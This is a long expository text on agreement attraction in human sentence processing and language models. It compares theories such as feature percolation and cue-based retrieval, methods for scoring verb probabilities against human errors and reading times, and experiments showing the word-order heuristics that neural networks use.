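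In *The grammaticality asymmetry in agreement attraction reflects response bias*, Hammerly and his co-authors defend a storage account by arguing that readers' bias towards accepting sentences hides the effect on correct verbs. When they neutralised this bias in three judgement experiments, the asymmetry shrank or disappeared. Parker (2025), in *The Grammatical Asymmetry Revisited*, reviewed more than ninety experiments and found strong support for the asymmetry. The asymmetry is therefore hard to dismiss as a general finding, but response bias could still cause part of it in judgement tasks.

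### Errors in finding the subject again

Cue-based retrieval places the error at the verb. On this account, readers correctly store "the key" as singular, but at the verb they have to search memory for its subject by matching features. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, give the example of "are", which cues readers to look for a noun that is both a subject and plural.

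| Noun in memory | Subject? | Plural? | Cues matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | yes | no | 1 |
| cabinets | no | yes | 1 |
| cabinet | no | no | 0 |

When readers reach "are" after "the key to the cabinets", neither noun matches both cues (subject and plural), but each matches one, so readers sometimes retrieve the wrong noun. If they retrieve "key", they notice the number is wrong and lose time trying to repair the sentence. If they retrieve "cabinets", the verb seems fine and they read on. After "the key to the cabinet", they have little reason to retrieve anything except "key", so on average they read "are" faster after "cabinets" than after "cabinet".

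When the verb is "is", "key" matches every cue, and readers almost always retrieve it. Lago and colleagues describe versions of the theory in which "is" also provides a singular cue. "Cabinet" matches that cue and competes slightly with "key", but "cabinets" does not, so a plural attractor should make the correct verb slightly easier to read. Wagers and colleagues also suggest that readers might search memory only when something seems wrong. Readers expect a singular verb after "the key" and don't need to search if they get one. All these versions predict attraction with wrong verbs and no disruption with correct ones.

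A search by features need not follow a path through the tree, so "musicians" can interfere from outside the clause. For the same reason, retrieval does not by itself explain why prepositional phrases attract more than relative clauses, or why the middle of three nouns attracts more than the last. Wagers and colleagues discuss a proposal by Badecker and Lewis that phrases higher in the tree are more active in memory, which would produce both differences. But Arehalli and Linzen object that the retrieval theory does not specify which cues people use. If a prediction fails, it is hard to tell whether the theory is wrong or only the cues were chosen badly.

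Some choices can at least be tested. One is whether to include grammatical case, the marking that shows a noun's role in the sentence, as Turk and Neu (2026) do in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*. If case matters, an attractor should interfere more when its form could also be a subject's. In German, "die Demonstrationen" ("the demonstrations") could be a subject but "den Demonstrationen" could not, and German speakers do make more agreement errors after the first. When they tested a German version of GPT-2, a transformer language model, both kinds of attractor raised the probability of the wrong verb by about the same amount.

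In the English GPT-2, Turk and Neu found that changing "garden" to "gardens" in "the statue in the elves' garden" made a wrong plural verb about four times as probable. Changing "elf's" to "elves'" in "the statue in the elf's gardens" made it only about one and a half times as probable. This result seems to fit the theory better, because "gardens" could be a subject and "elves'" could not, but the nearest-noun heuristic makes the same prediction because "gardens" is also the noun nearest the verb.

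Storage and retrieval errors may both occur, and *Number feature distortion modulates cue-based retrieval in reading* (Yadav, Smith and colleagues, 2023) combines them in one account. One way to separate them is to ask readers afterwards what the sentence meant. After reading about a rusty key to some cabinets, someone who stored the wrong number might remember several rusty keys, while someone who retrieved the wrong noun might remember rusty cabinets. *Representation distortion contributes to agreement attraction in comprehension* presents partial evidence that readers get the number wrong rather than the noun.

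These theories of reading need adjusting before they apply to language models. A reader who searches for the subject of "are" has already seen that the verb is plural. A language model assigns probabilities to "is" and "are" at the same time, before either appears, so it is more like a speaker who has not yet chosen a verb. Whatever makes "are" more probable normally makes "is" less probable, whether the model has stored the wrong number or retrieved the wrong noun.

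### Heuristics a model could learn from text

The simplest candidates are giving the verb the number of the nearest noun and giving it the number of the first noun. A good model could not always do either, because the nearest noun has the wrong number after phrases like "the key to the cabinets", and the first noun does after phrases like "the composers that the song". It might still rely on either some of the time.

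A model could also favour one verb form regardless of the nouns. Linzen and Leonard note that always choosing the singular would be right for 68% of the verbs in a large set of Wikipedia sentences. But preferences based on frequency would vary from verb to verb. Michaelov and Arnett found that "is" is more common than "are" in the training text, but that the plural form is more common for every other verb they tested. The plural form "admire", for example, also appears in phrases such as "to admire". The models' early preference for "is" therefore did not extend to the other verbs, and they preferred "admire" to "admires".

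In the next phase of training, these models became sensitive to the noun just before the verb, and attractors in that position began to cause many errors. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learned how common each word is, then which pairs of words occur together, and then longer sequences. A model may therefore use different heuristics at different times, or several at once.

Another heuristic is to predict a plural verb whenever a sentence has several subjects, which a network might learn from sentences such as "the guard and the author are here". *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) offers this as a possible reason why one network made many errors inside relative clauses when both subjects were singular, as in "the author that the guard like". Attraction cannot explain these errors, because these sentences contain no plural noun.

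Linzen and Leonard describe a heuristic that is easier to mistake for a grasp of structure, the assumption that relative clauses are short. After "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers", the next verb belongs to "tigers" and should be plural. A network with this heuristic may behave as if the clause had already ended and choose a singular verb to match "lion". After "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate", the clause has ended, and the same heuristic helps the network ignore "tigers". Lengthening the clause should therefore cause more errors on the verb inside the clause and fewer on the main verb that follows. A system that correctly identified the end of the clause should not show this reversal.

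### A toy system

A system might apply the structural rule 90% of the time and make the verb agree with the nearest noun the other 10%. It would make an error only when it used the nearest noun and that noun differed in number from the subject.

| Preamble | Nearest noun | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | singular | 0% |
| The keys to the cabinets | plural | 0% |
| The key to the cabinets | plural | 10% |
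| The keys to the cabinet | singular | 10% |
| The tape from the singers | plural | 10% |
| The tape that promoted the singers | plural | 10% |
| The threat to the presidents of the company | singular | 0% |
| The threat to the president of the companies | plural | 10% |

On Kuncoro and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, about 95% of which have no attractor, this system would be right at least 99% of the time. It also shows an attraction effect, with an error rate close to the human average of 13% that Wagers and colleagues cite for preambles like "the key to the cabinets". But the rest of its error pattern doesn't match people's. It has no number asymmetry and treats prepositional phrases and relative clauses alike. With stacked phrases, only the last noun attracts, whereas people make more errors when the middle noun is plural.

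Adding a constant preference for plural verbs to the system produces the number asymmetry. Suppose this preference doubles the odds of a plural verb in every sentence. After "the key to the cabinets", the odds of a plural verb rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, so the error rate rises from 10% to 18%. After "the keys to the cabinet", the odds of the correct plural verb rise from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. When the nouns match, the system still makes no errors, because doubling odds of zero changes nothing. The resulting asymmetry is much like the human one, although the preference does not depend on the structure of the sentence or on the marking of plural nouns.

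Testing several verbs can help show where the asymmetry between singular and plural attractors comes from. If it comes from a preference for more frequent verb forms, models should favour "admire" over "admires" but "is" over "are". The asymmetry would then reverse with "is" and "are", and singular attractors would cause more errors than plural ones. An asymmetry that comes from the nouns, as in percolation or Marking and Morphing, should keep the same direction with every verb.

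A system could also imitate the difference between prepositional phrases and relative clauses. If it made the verb agree with the nearest noun 10% of the time after a preposition but only 5% of the time after the word "that", it would make more errors with prepositional phrases, as humans do, by recognising a single word. To detect this, researchers would need to test relative clauses without "that", such as "the tape the singers recorded".

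Even the grammaticality asymmetry, a large effect on wrong verbs and almost none on correct ones, can result from how researchers measure attraction. Suppose that the probability of "are" is 1% after "the key to the cabinet" and 10% after "the key to the cabinets", and that "is" gets the rest. The plural attractor then raises the probability of "are" by 9 percentage points and lowers that of "is" by the same amount. But researchers often compare models with readers by surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, in bits. The surprisal of "are" falls by 3.3 bits while that of "is" rises by only 0.14, a difference due to the logarithm alone.

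### Which contrasts separate the mechanisms

An attraction effect alone barely distinguishes between the candidate mechanisms. It rules out a structural rule that never fails and a model that relies only on the first noun or on the more frequent verb form, but nearly every other candidate predicts it. Von der Malsburg and Padó found that transformers reliably show the effect with prepositional phrases, where a plural attractor made a wrong plural verb about five times as probable. That result is compatible with percolation, Marking and Morphing, retrieval errors and occasional copying of the nearest noun's number.

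The table below compares the predictions across conditions. In the last column, "harder" means slower reading for a person and a lower probability for a model. The retrieval row describes readers, on the assumption that nouns deep in the tree are as easy to retrieve as others. The short-clause row describes a system that otherwise follows the structural rule.

| Mechanism | Plural attractor, singular subject | Singular attractor, plural subject | Prepositional phrase or relative clause | Two stacked phrases | Plural attractor before a singular subject | Correct verb after a plural attractor |
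|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature percolation | Errors | None | Phrase attracts more | Middle noun attracts more | None | Harder |
| Marking and Morphing | Errors | Almost none | Phrase attracts more | Middle noun attracts more | Few errors | Harder |
| Cue-based retrieval | Errors | Few errors | No difference | No difference | Errors | Unchanged or easier |
| Rule 90%, nearest noun 10% | Errors | Equally many errors | No difference | Only last noun attracts | None | Harder |
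| The same, preferring plural verbs | Errors | Fewer errors | No difference | Only last noun attracts | None | Harder |
| First noun | None | None | No difference | Neither attracts | Always wrong | Unchanged |
| More frequent form, "is" | None | Always wrong, as with any plural subject | No difference | Neither attracts | None | Unchanged |
| Short relative clauses | None | None | Clause attracts more | Neither attracts | Errors in long clauses | Unchanged |
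| Does the contrast separate them? | Hardly | Yes, if the test includes several verbs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly in readers |

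## Measuring a model's errors so that they compare with human ones

To compare a language model's probabilities with people's errors and reading times, researchers need a linking function, a stated rule that turns the probabilities into a predicted error rate or reading time. The same probabilities can show a clear attraction effect under one rule and no errors under another.

### Three ways to score a verb

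The simplest rule is pairwise accuracy. If $c$ is the preamble, $v_+$ the correct verb form and $v_-$ the wrong one, the model passes when

$$P(v_+ \mid c) > P(v_- \mid c),$$

and its score is the share of preambles on which it passes. A model that finds "is" barely more probable than "are" gets the same score as one that would almost never produce "are".

To predict how often a speaker would say the wrong verb, Arehalli and Linzen use a function that they call one-sample:

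$$E(c) = \frac{P(v_- \mid c)}{P(v_+ \mid c) + P(v_- \mid c)}$$

The one-sample function gives the probability of the wrong verb form after rescaling the probabilities of the two forms to add up to 1. It treats the speaker's choice as a single random draw between them. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, one LSTM gave "is" a probability of 5.9% and "are" 3.3%, while the most probable next word was "of", at 26%. Pairwise accuracy counts this as a success, but the one-sample function predicts the wrong verb 36% of the time. The second result is closer to human behaviour, since people make errors on a given preamble only some of the time.

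The two rules are the ends of a scale set by how many times the model draws between the two forms before producing the one it drew most often. If the wrong form has a 20% chance on each draw, the error rate is 20% with one draw, 10% with three and 6% with five, and it approaches zero as the number of draws grows. Arehalli and Linzen suggest that people under time pressure may resemble a model with few draws, while people proofreading at leisure may resemble one with many. They did not fit the number of draws to human data, so a model's absolute error rate depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice. That choice does not affect the ranking of the conditions, because a higher chance of drawing the wrong form gives a higher error rate for any number of draws.

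For reading experiments, the usual measure is the verb's surprisal in bits:

$$S(v \mid c) = -\log_2 P(v \mid c)$$

Human reading times rise roughly linearly with surprisal, so a verb whose surprisal in a model is two bits higher should add about twice as much reading time as one whose surprisal is one bit higher. If an attractor makes a wrong verb easier to read, that verb's surprisal should be lower after "the key to the cabinets" than after "the key to the cabinet".

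This comparison is less tightly controlled than the one-sample function because it uses two different preambles. If the model expected a verb of any kind more strongly after "cabinets", both "is" and "are" would become more probable, and the surprisal of "are" would fall for reasons unrelated to agreement. The one-sample function cancels any change that multiplies both probabilities equally. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) makes the general point that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely its message is and on whether it is grammatical. To isolate grammar, researchers have to compare sentences with nearly the same message. When they use surprisal, they should therefore always report it for the correct verb as well as the wrong one.

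Some test sets compare the probabilities of whole sentences instead. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which covers many languages, does this so that the same measure works whether the subject comes before or after the verb. Measuring at the verb is better for English, because the subject nearly always comes first and a whole-sentence score would also include the words after the verb.

### From bits to error rates

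Surprisals are easy to convert into one-sample error rates. If the wrong verb costs $d$ more bits than the right one, the right one is $2^d$ times as probable, and so

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 2^d}, \qquad d = S(v_- \mid c) - S(v_+ \mid c).$$

Von der Malsburg and Padó report average surprisals from eleven transformers for sentences such as "the slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed to get attention". For singular subjects, the averages give:

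| Preamble | Right verb | Wrong verb | Gap | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster | 5.51 bits | 12.73 bits | 7.22 bits | 0.7% |
| The slogan on the posters | 5.40 bits | 10.36 bits | 4.96 bits | 3.1% |

Without an attractor, the right verb has a probability of about 1 in 46 and the wrong one about 1 in 6,800. The right verb is 149 times as probable, which implies one error in every 150 draws between the two. With an attractor, the right verb's probability is similar, at about 1 in 42, but the wrong verb's rises to 1 in 1,300, which implies one error in 32.

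The attractor makes errors more than four times as common. Pairwise accuracy might not show this increase, because the right verb remains far more probable than the wrong one in both rows, and a model could score 100% with and without attractors.

The conversion is only illustrative, because it starts from averages. Suppose the gap is 1 bit for one sentence and 9 bits for another. The average gap of 5 bits implies an error rate of 3%, but the two sentences have error rates of 33% and 0.2%, which average 17%. To estimate an error rate, researchers should convert the gap for each sentence and model before averaging.

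### Which sentences to include

A complete design crosses the number of the subject, the number of the distractor and the grammaticality of the verb, which gives eight versions of every sentence. Experimenters have to show readers all eight, but they need to give a model only the four preambles, since it assigns probabilities to both verb forms after each one. Von der Malsburg and Padó tested all eight versions because a good account of attraction must also predict the conditions in which people show no effect. Most earlier studies of transformers had tested only those in which people show one.

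In this design, "without an attractor" means that the second noun matches the subject in number, as in "the slogan on the poster". But a matching noun might help the model choose the right verb. If a model errs on 2% of preambles with no second noun, 1% with a matching noun and 5% with a mismatching one, its attraction effect is 4 percentage points, of which 3 come from interference and 1 from the matching noun's help. Michaelov and Arnett added versions without the prepositional phrase, such as "the athlete knows", which make it possible to separate the two effects.

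In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) point out that these short versions have their own problem. After "the officer", "experience" can be a plural verb or a noun, as in "the officer experience", so a model that gives a higher probability to "experience" than to "experiences" may not have made an agreement error. This ambiguity is much less likely when a phrase separates the subject from the verb, and it does not arise with "is" and "are".

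It is best to test models on the sentences from the human experiments, because human results are already available for them. Arehalli and Linzen did this as far as they could, but their LSTMs' vocabulary included only words that were reasonably common in the training text, so they had to replace "fire-eater" with "performer" and "memo" with "letter", for example. Current models represent rare words as sequences of smaller pieces, so they can usually process the original sentences unchanged.

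### Which verbs to test

Arehalli and Linzen simulated the completion experiments using only "is" and "are", which are very common and fit almost any subject. They then repeated one of these simulations with 557 pairs of verb forms. The attraction effect remained but was larger for more frequent verbs. This may be because the networks had not learned very well whether rare verb forms were singular or plural. If a model has barely learned that "stimulates" is singular, neither the subject nor an attractor will much affect whether it selects that form.

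Differences between verbs can look like differences between constructions. In von der Malsburg and Padó's materials, the sentences with prepositional phrases used "was" and "were", while those with relative clauses used verbs such as "wants" and "want". The correct verb had an average surprisal of about 5.5 bits in the first set and 11.2 in the second, so it was roughly fifty times less probable in the sentences with relative clauses. Von der Malsburg and Padó acknowledge that this might help explain why the models looked less human-like on those sentences. A fair comparison between the constructions needs the same verbs in both.

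Newman and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on the list of verbs. They examined targeted syntactic evaluation, which means testing a model on sentence pairs built to differ in one grammatical property. The sentence templates from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* come with only a few verbs each, and Newman and colleagues replaced these with a much longer list, $L$. They then calculated two scores, where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the right and wrong forms of a verb $\ell$. The equally weighted score is the share of all verbs for which the model prefers the right form:

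$$\text{EW} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \mathbf{1}\left[P(\ell_+ \mid c) > P(\ell_- \mid c)\right]$$

The model-weighted score gives more weight to the verbs that the model is likely to use:

$$\text{MW} = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{\ell \in L} \left[P(\ell_+ \mid c) + P(\ell_- \mid c)\right]}$$

In one toy example, a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", but also gives "exists" a higher probability than "exist". If those are the only verbs tested, its equally weighted score is 0.5. If "are" and "exist" together have 70% of the probability given to the four forms, its model-weighted score is 0.7. A test that used only "is" and "are" would give the model a perfect score of 1.0.

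The results for GPT-2, averaged over sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, show a similar drop:

| Score | GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy with the usual few verbs | 0.96 |
| Equally weighted, 1,265 verbs | 0.76 |
| Model-weighted, 1,265 verbs | 0.84 |

Testing a model on a short list of verbs can also make it look worse than it is. For "the senators that the skater ___ are young", the original list contained "like", "hate" and "love". BERT, a transformer that fills in gaps using the words on both sides, gave "like" a higher probability than the correct "likes", so it scored two out of three. But its most likely verb was "meet", and it gave the correct form "meets" a probability of 20% and "meet" only 5%.

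The model-weighted score seems better for comparison with speakers, because people in completion experiments choose their own verbs. Subtracting it from 1 gives the one-sample error rate for a whole pool of verbs instead of a single pair. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which searches for the parts of a model responsible for agreement, also adds up probabilities over about 1,100 pairs.

The equally weighted score is closer to a test of the structural rule, since copying the subject's number should work with any verb. But a model with a low score may still have found the subject and stored its number, without having learned which form of a rare verb is plural.

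### Verbs in several pieces

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. For some verbs in Michaelov and Arnett's test, the plural form was one token and the singular form was two. The probability of a two-token word is the probability of its first token times the probability of the second given the first, so the word's surprisal in bits is the sum of the two tokens' surprisals.

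Adding up the surprisal of a word's tokens does not always make the comparison fair. Suppose a model splits "admires" into "admire" and "s". The probability of the token "admire" then includes every case in which "s" comes next, so it can never be lower than the probability of "admires", even when the singular verb is more likely. Researchers can correct this by counting "admire" as the plural verb only when the next token starts a new word.

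Michaelov and Arnett analysed one-token and two-token verbs separately. Von der Malsburg and Padó added up the scores of each verb's tokens and checked that their main results stayed the same without verbs split into several tokens. Newman and colleagues kept only verbs with both forms in one token, which reduced their list from 3,562 verbs to between 980 and 1,265, depending on the model. This filter makes the pairs more comparable within a model, but it removes many rare verbs and means that each model is tested on a different set.

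### Which models to test

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to answer requests, which also changes the probabilities it assigns to words. If an instruction-tuned model gives "are" a low probability after "the key to the cabinets", it may have learned agreement from text, or the later training may have rewarded polished answers. Von der Malsburg and Padó used only base models because they wanted to know what next-word prediction alone produces. Their models had between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, a range in which earlier studies had found the best match with human reading times. Their results may not apply to today's much larger models.

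Two networks with the same design and training text can behave differently because training starts from random weights, so testing one shows only how that one behaves. Arehalli and Linzen trained five copies of each of their LSTMs from different starting weights, and Michaelov and Arnett used ten training runs for each model size. Repeated training is too expensive for the largest models, which developers usually train only once.

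Testing several sizes of one model gives much weaker evidence than testing the same number of models from different families, because models in a family tend to share their design and training text. On the sentences with prepositional phrases, von der Malsburg and Padó found that surprisals correlated at 0.93 to 0.98 between models in the same family, and at 0.77 between the least similar pair from different families.

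### Asking for a judgement

Many researchers ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) did this with two versions of GPT-3 and with ChatGPT in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They tested eight grammatical phenomena, including attraction, with ten sentences each, and asked about every sentence ten times. The models were right only 57% of the time, and they changed their answer to a repeated question about a fifth of the time. They also said "yes" 75% of the time, although half of the sentences were ungrammatical.

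Attraction was the only phenomenon for which the models did better than chance on ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues suggest that attraction sentences are easier because a model can match the verb to a noun that fits its meaning, without analysing the structure. But their test has only five ungrammatical sentences per phenomenon, too few to give an error profile.

The bias towards "yes" is a serious problem for studies of attraction. A similar bias may cause part of the grammaticality asymmetry in people, and asking a model for yes-or-no judgements brings the same problem into its results. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two verb forms, because the model then doesn't have to accept or reject a sentence.

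Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that prompting a model also tests its ability to understand and answer the question. A researcher can measure the probabilities the model assigns to "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that understood and performed the task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but the six models that Hu and Levy tested did not. Direct measurement generally gave results that were as good or better, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt became less like ordinary word prediction. A model that fails when prompted may therefore still have the grammatical knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that this problem particularly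 affects small models, which may struggle with the question.

These studies used models several generations old, and newer results are more favourable to prompting. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compares the two methods on instruction-tuned models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, using sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis. Prompting worked only with sufficiently large models, but it could be more reliable than probabilities for sentences unlike those the model normally writes. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which prompted judgements slightly outperformed probabilities in large models.

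However, judgements can be more accurate and still miss attraction. A person can say "the key to the cabinets are" and then notice the mistake when asked. Likewise, a large model may judge the sentence correctly because the example, or a grammar rule that covers it, was in its training data, while its next-word probabilities still show interference from "cabinets". If the model reasons at length before it answers, its judgement is more like careful proofreading than fluent speech. Prompted judgements should therefore be compared with human judgements, and next-word probabilities with human completions and reading times.

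### Models that reveal no probabilities

Measuring a model's token probabilities directly requires access that companies may not provide. Hu and Levy report that, two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI removed the option to look up the probability of any chosen token for one of its models. They therefore recommend open models.

With a closed model, the best substitute is to repeat Bock and Miller's experiment. The researcher gives the model a preamble many times and asks it to continue the sentence. The researcher counts only verbs that show number, as with human speakers, and discards replies that change the preamble. The share of these verbs that are wrong estimates the error rate. This method doesn't ask the model for a judgement, but the request is still a prompt, and its wording may matter.

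The temperature setting, which controls how random the model's choices are, must be the same throughout. At a temperature of 1, the model draws words according to its probabilities, as the one-sample function assumes. At 0, it always produces the most probable word, which hides small attraction effects just as pairwise accuracy does.

This approach needs a lot of samples. If the true error rate is 3%, a thousand usable completions will contain about 30 errors, and the estimate will have a margin of error of about one percentage point. That is enough to distinguish 3% from 0.7%, but not from 2.5%. The samples should also come from many different preambles, since a thousand continuations of "the key to the cabinets" provide little evidence about other sentences. Before relying on the method, researchers can try it on an open model and check that the sampled error rates match those calculated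 from the model's probabilities.

### Testing the differences

Von der Malsburg and Padó's analysis of singular and plural subjects with verbs that don't agree with them used 24 sets of sentences, 11 models and 4 conditions, which gave 1,056 surprisal values. These values are not independent, because some sentences are hard for every model and some models give high surprisals to every sentence. Researchers handle this with mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average effect of an attractor while allowing for differences between sentences and between models. This kind of analysis treats each model like a participant in a human experiment.

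Ideally, the regression would also let the size of the attraction effect vary between sentences or models. Von der Malsburg and Padó tried to include this, as did Arehalli and Linzen, but the calculations did not reliably reach a solution, so both pairs let only the overall level vary. This simplification tends to make an average effect look more certain than it is, especially if the effect differs between models.

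The claim that prepositional phrases cause more attraction than relative clauses describes an interaction, which is a difference between two attraction effects. As in human studies, researchers have to test that difference directly, and Arehalli and Linzen did so for each of their comparisons.

The result of such a test can depend on the scale used to measure errors. Suppose an attractor multiplies the odds of a wrong verb by five in both constructions, but one starts from an error rate of 1% and the other from 4%. The rates rise to about 5% and 17%. The second increase is more than three times as large in percentage points, but the change in the odds is the same. Arehalli and Linzen analysed error rates with beta regression, a method for values between 0 and 1 that usually works with odds, so their method would show no interaction here, while a comparison of raw percentages would show a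 large one. It is therefore safest to choose the scale before seeing the results, and to analyse the human data on the same scale as the model's.

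## Separating grammatical structure from word order

In most test sentences the attractor is also the last noun before the verb, so a model's wrong verb could come from an error about the structure or from relying on word order. To find out which, Linzen and Leonard examined one difference between people and neural networks in a series of narrower tests, and found a heuristic other than agreement with the nearest noun.

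### People and networks on the same preambles

Linzen and Leonard began with Bock and Cutting's preambles, such as "the demo tape from the popular rock singers" and "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers". They recruited 384 people online, who each read 32 of these preambles among 56 others and chose between "is" and "are". A third saw the whole preamble at once and had no time limit. Another third saw the words appear one at a time, and the rest pressed a key to reveal each word. These last two groups had 1.5 seconds to choose, because Linzen and Leonard suspected that people under time pressure would fall back on word order and make errors more like a network's.

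The results did not support this. People with unlimited time made somewhat fewer errors, but in all three groups attractors caused errors, and plural attractors caused more than singular ones. When Linzen and Leonard combined the groups and looked only at singular subjects with plural attractors, prepositional phrases led to more errors than relative clauses, as in Bock and Cutting's original experiment. The difference was small, and attraction was significantly stronger after prepositional phrases in only one of the three groups.

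Linzen and Leonard then gave the same preambles to 40 LSTMs, twenty with 50 hidden units and twenty with 1,000. They had trained the networks on about 1.27 million shortened Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They left out five of the 32 sets of preambles because the networks often failed on them even without an attractor, mostly due to rare words. On the rest, the networks made no errors when the two nouns matched in number, and they showed both attraction and the number asymmetry, as people do.

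But the networks made far more errors after relative clauses than after prepositional phrases, the reverse of the human pattern. In their worst condition, the smaller networks chose the wrong verb number 30% of the time and the larger ones 24%. A twentyfold increase in hidden units lowered the error rate slightly but did not change the pattern.

People chose the wrong verb 22.6% of the time when a singular subject had a plural attractor in a relative clause. Some of these errors were probably lapses of attention, since people also erred about 7% of the time with no attractor. The networks' error rate with relative clauses was close to the human rate, but they made fewer errors than people when the attractor was in a prepositional phrase. A test that used only relative clauses would have missed this difference.

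Doing better than people when the distracting noun follows a preposition is weak evidence of a structural rule. As Linzen and Leonard point out, a network can safely ignore such a noun, because it is almost never the subject of the next verb. No such shortcut works after "that". The next verb agrees with "tape" in "the tape that promoted the singers", but with "singers" in "the tape that the singers". To get both right, a network has to work out where the relative clause ends.

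### Two nouns in one clause

In their second experiment, Linzen and Leonard put two possible attractors into one relative clause, as in "the bird that ate the worms near the trees". They kept the subject singular, made each attractor singular or plural, and in some versions replaced "the worms" with "quickly". They tested 144 people and excluded 22 who did badly on the unrelated preambles.

People's errors depended mainly on whether the noun nearer the subject, "worm", was singular or plural. Whether "tree" was singular or plural made no significant difference, although it stood right before the verb. When both attractors were plural ("the worms near the trees"), the error rate was only 12.7%, no higher than with "worms" and a singular "tree".

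The larger networks matched part of this pattern. A plural "worms" raised their error rate, while a plural "trees" on its own caused very few errors. Unlike the people in this experiment, the networks made the most errors when both nouns were plural. This accumulation is weak evidence for a surface heuristic, because Marking and Morphing also adds up the contributions of all the nouns in the phrase.

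"Worms" is nearer to the subject than "trees" is, and it directly follows the verb of the relative clause instead of a preposition. Either difference could explain why the networks' response to "worms" looks like the human preference for the structurally closer noun. To separate the two explanations, Linzen and Leonard reversed the order of the nouns, as in "the bird near the trees that eats the worms", and tested the networks again.

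| Order | Noun that attracted people | Noun that attracted the networks |
|---|---|---|
| The bird that ate the worms near the trees | worms | mainly worms |
| The bird near the trees that eats the worms | not tested | worms |

"Trees" still did not affect the networks' errors, even though it was now the noun closer to the subject. The networks had matched people on the original sentences because the noun near the subject, which affected people's errors, was also the noun in the relative clause, which affected the networks' errors. Linzen and Leonard tested the reversed sentences only on the networks, so the expectation that "trees" would affect people's errors rests on the original order and on Franck and colleagues' stacked phrases. Still, the networks' results alone show that nearness to the subject did not drive their errors.

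### The assumption that relative clauses are short

Reversing the order also more than doubled the networks' error rate. The nearest-noun heuristic does not explain this well, even though "worms" now stood next to the verb, because it also predicts many errors when "trees" is the last noun, and the networks made very few there. Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks used the length of a relative clause to determine whether it had ended. After "that ate the worms near the trees", a network would treat the clause as finished and make the next verb agree with "bird". After the shorter "that eats the worms", it might still predict a verb for "worms".

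To test this, they varied the length of the clause directly:

- The lion that the tigers (ate)
- The lion that the hungry tigers (ate)
- The lion that the extremely hungry tigers (ate)

The networks had to supply a verb both before and after "ate". As the clause grew longer, they made more errors before "ate" and fewer after it, the reversal that the short-clause heuristic predicts.

Neither the structural rule nor the nearest-noun heuristic explains the errors before "ate". "Tigers" is the subject and also the last word before the verb, so the rule and the heuristic both give the right answer, but the networks shifted towards the number of "lion" as more adjectives were added. Poor memory does not explain the results either, since a network that lost information about "lion" over time should have done worse after "ate" in the longer clauses, and these networks did better.

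Linzen and Leonard concluded that the networks could not detect the end of a relative clause in an all-or-nothing way and relied on a graded estimate instead. The networks may have learned this estimate because it is usually right in ordinary text, where most relative clauses are probably short.

These were small networks with a single recurrent layer, trained only to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. The result shows how to detect a heuristic that ordinary test sentences don't reveal, but a language model trained on far more text may not have the same one. Von der Malsburg and Padó found that later transformers also depart from the human pattern in relative clauses, though a different heuristic could be responsible.

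### Word order in transformers

Some transformers still make more errors as attractors accumulate, as Linzen and Leonard's networks did. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts both images and text, on 2,800 pairs of sentences with zero to three prepositional phrases between subject and verb. Every noun in these phrases was an attractor, and accuracy fell as the number of attractors rose. Each extra attractor also moved the subject further from the verb, so the cause could be the distance or the added nouns. Linzen and Leonard avoided this problem by comparing "the tree" with "the trees", which changes the number of attractors but not the length.

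More attractors don't always lead to more errors. The 2024 review *Language Models as Models of Language* describes an earlier test in which BERT was nearly perfect on sentences with several attractors. BERT's input also includes the words after the verb, which may make the task easier.

The same review describes a contrast that keeps the nouns in place and changes only their grammatical roles. In "the boy promised the girls to behave himself", the pronoun refers to the boy, but in "the boy persuaded the girls to behave themselves", it refers to the girls. Lee and Schuster found that GPT-2 was nearly perfect when the pronoun referred to the closer noun and at chance when it referred to the subject with another noun in between. The test uses pronoun agreement instead of verb agreement, but its logic is the same as in the French sentences with *parle* and *dit*. A system that used the verb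 to work out the grammatical roles would have passed on both kinds of sentence.

To measure the effect of word order on subject-verb agreement, Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, moved the attractor within a clause of fixed length:

- The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs.
- The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs.

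In both sentences, six words separate "writer" from "climbs", and "journalists" is the last noun and the object of "knows", so neither the nearest-noun heuristic nor feature percolation predicts a difference. A mechanism that relies on which words often appear side by side predicts more errors when the attractor is next to the verb, because "journalists climb" is a common kind of sequence and "journalists climbs" is not.

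Zacharopoulos and colleagues tested two transformers. GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, had to predict the verb. A version of T5 trained further to correct grammar judged whole sentences. Both did much worse with the near attractor, coming close to chance, while the 34 people in the analysis mostly managed to ignore it.

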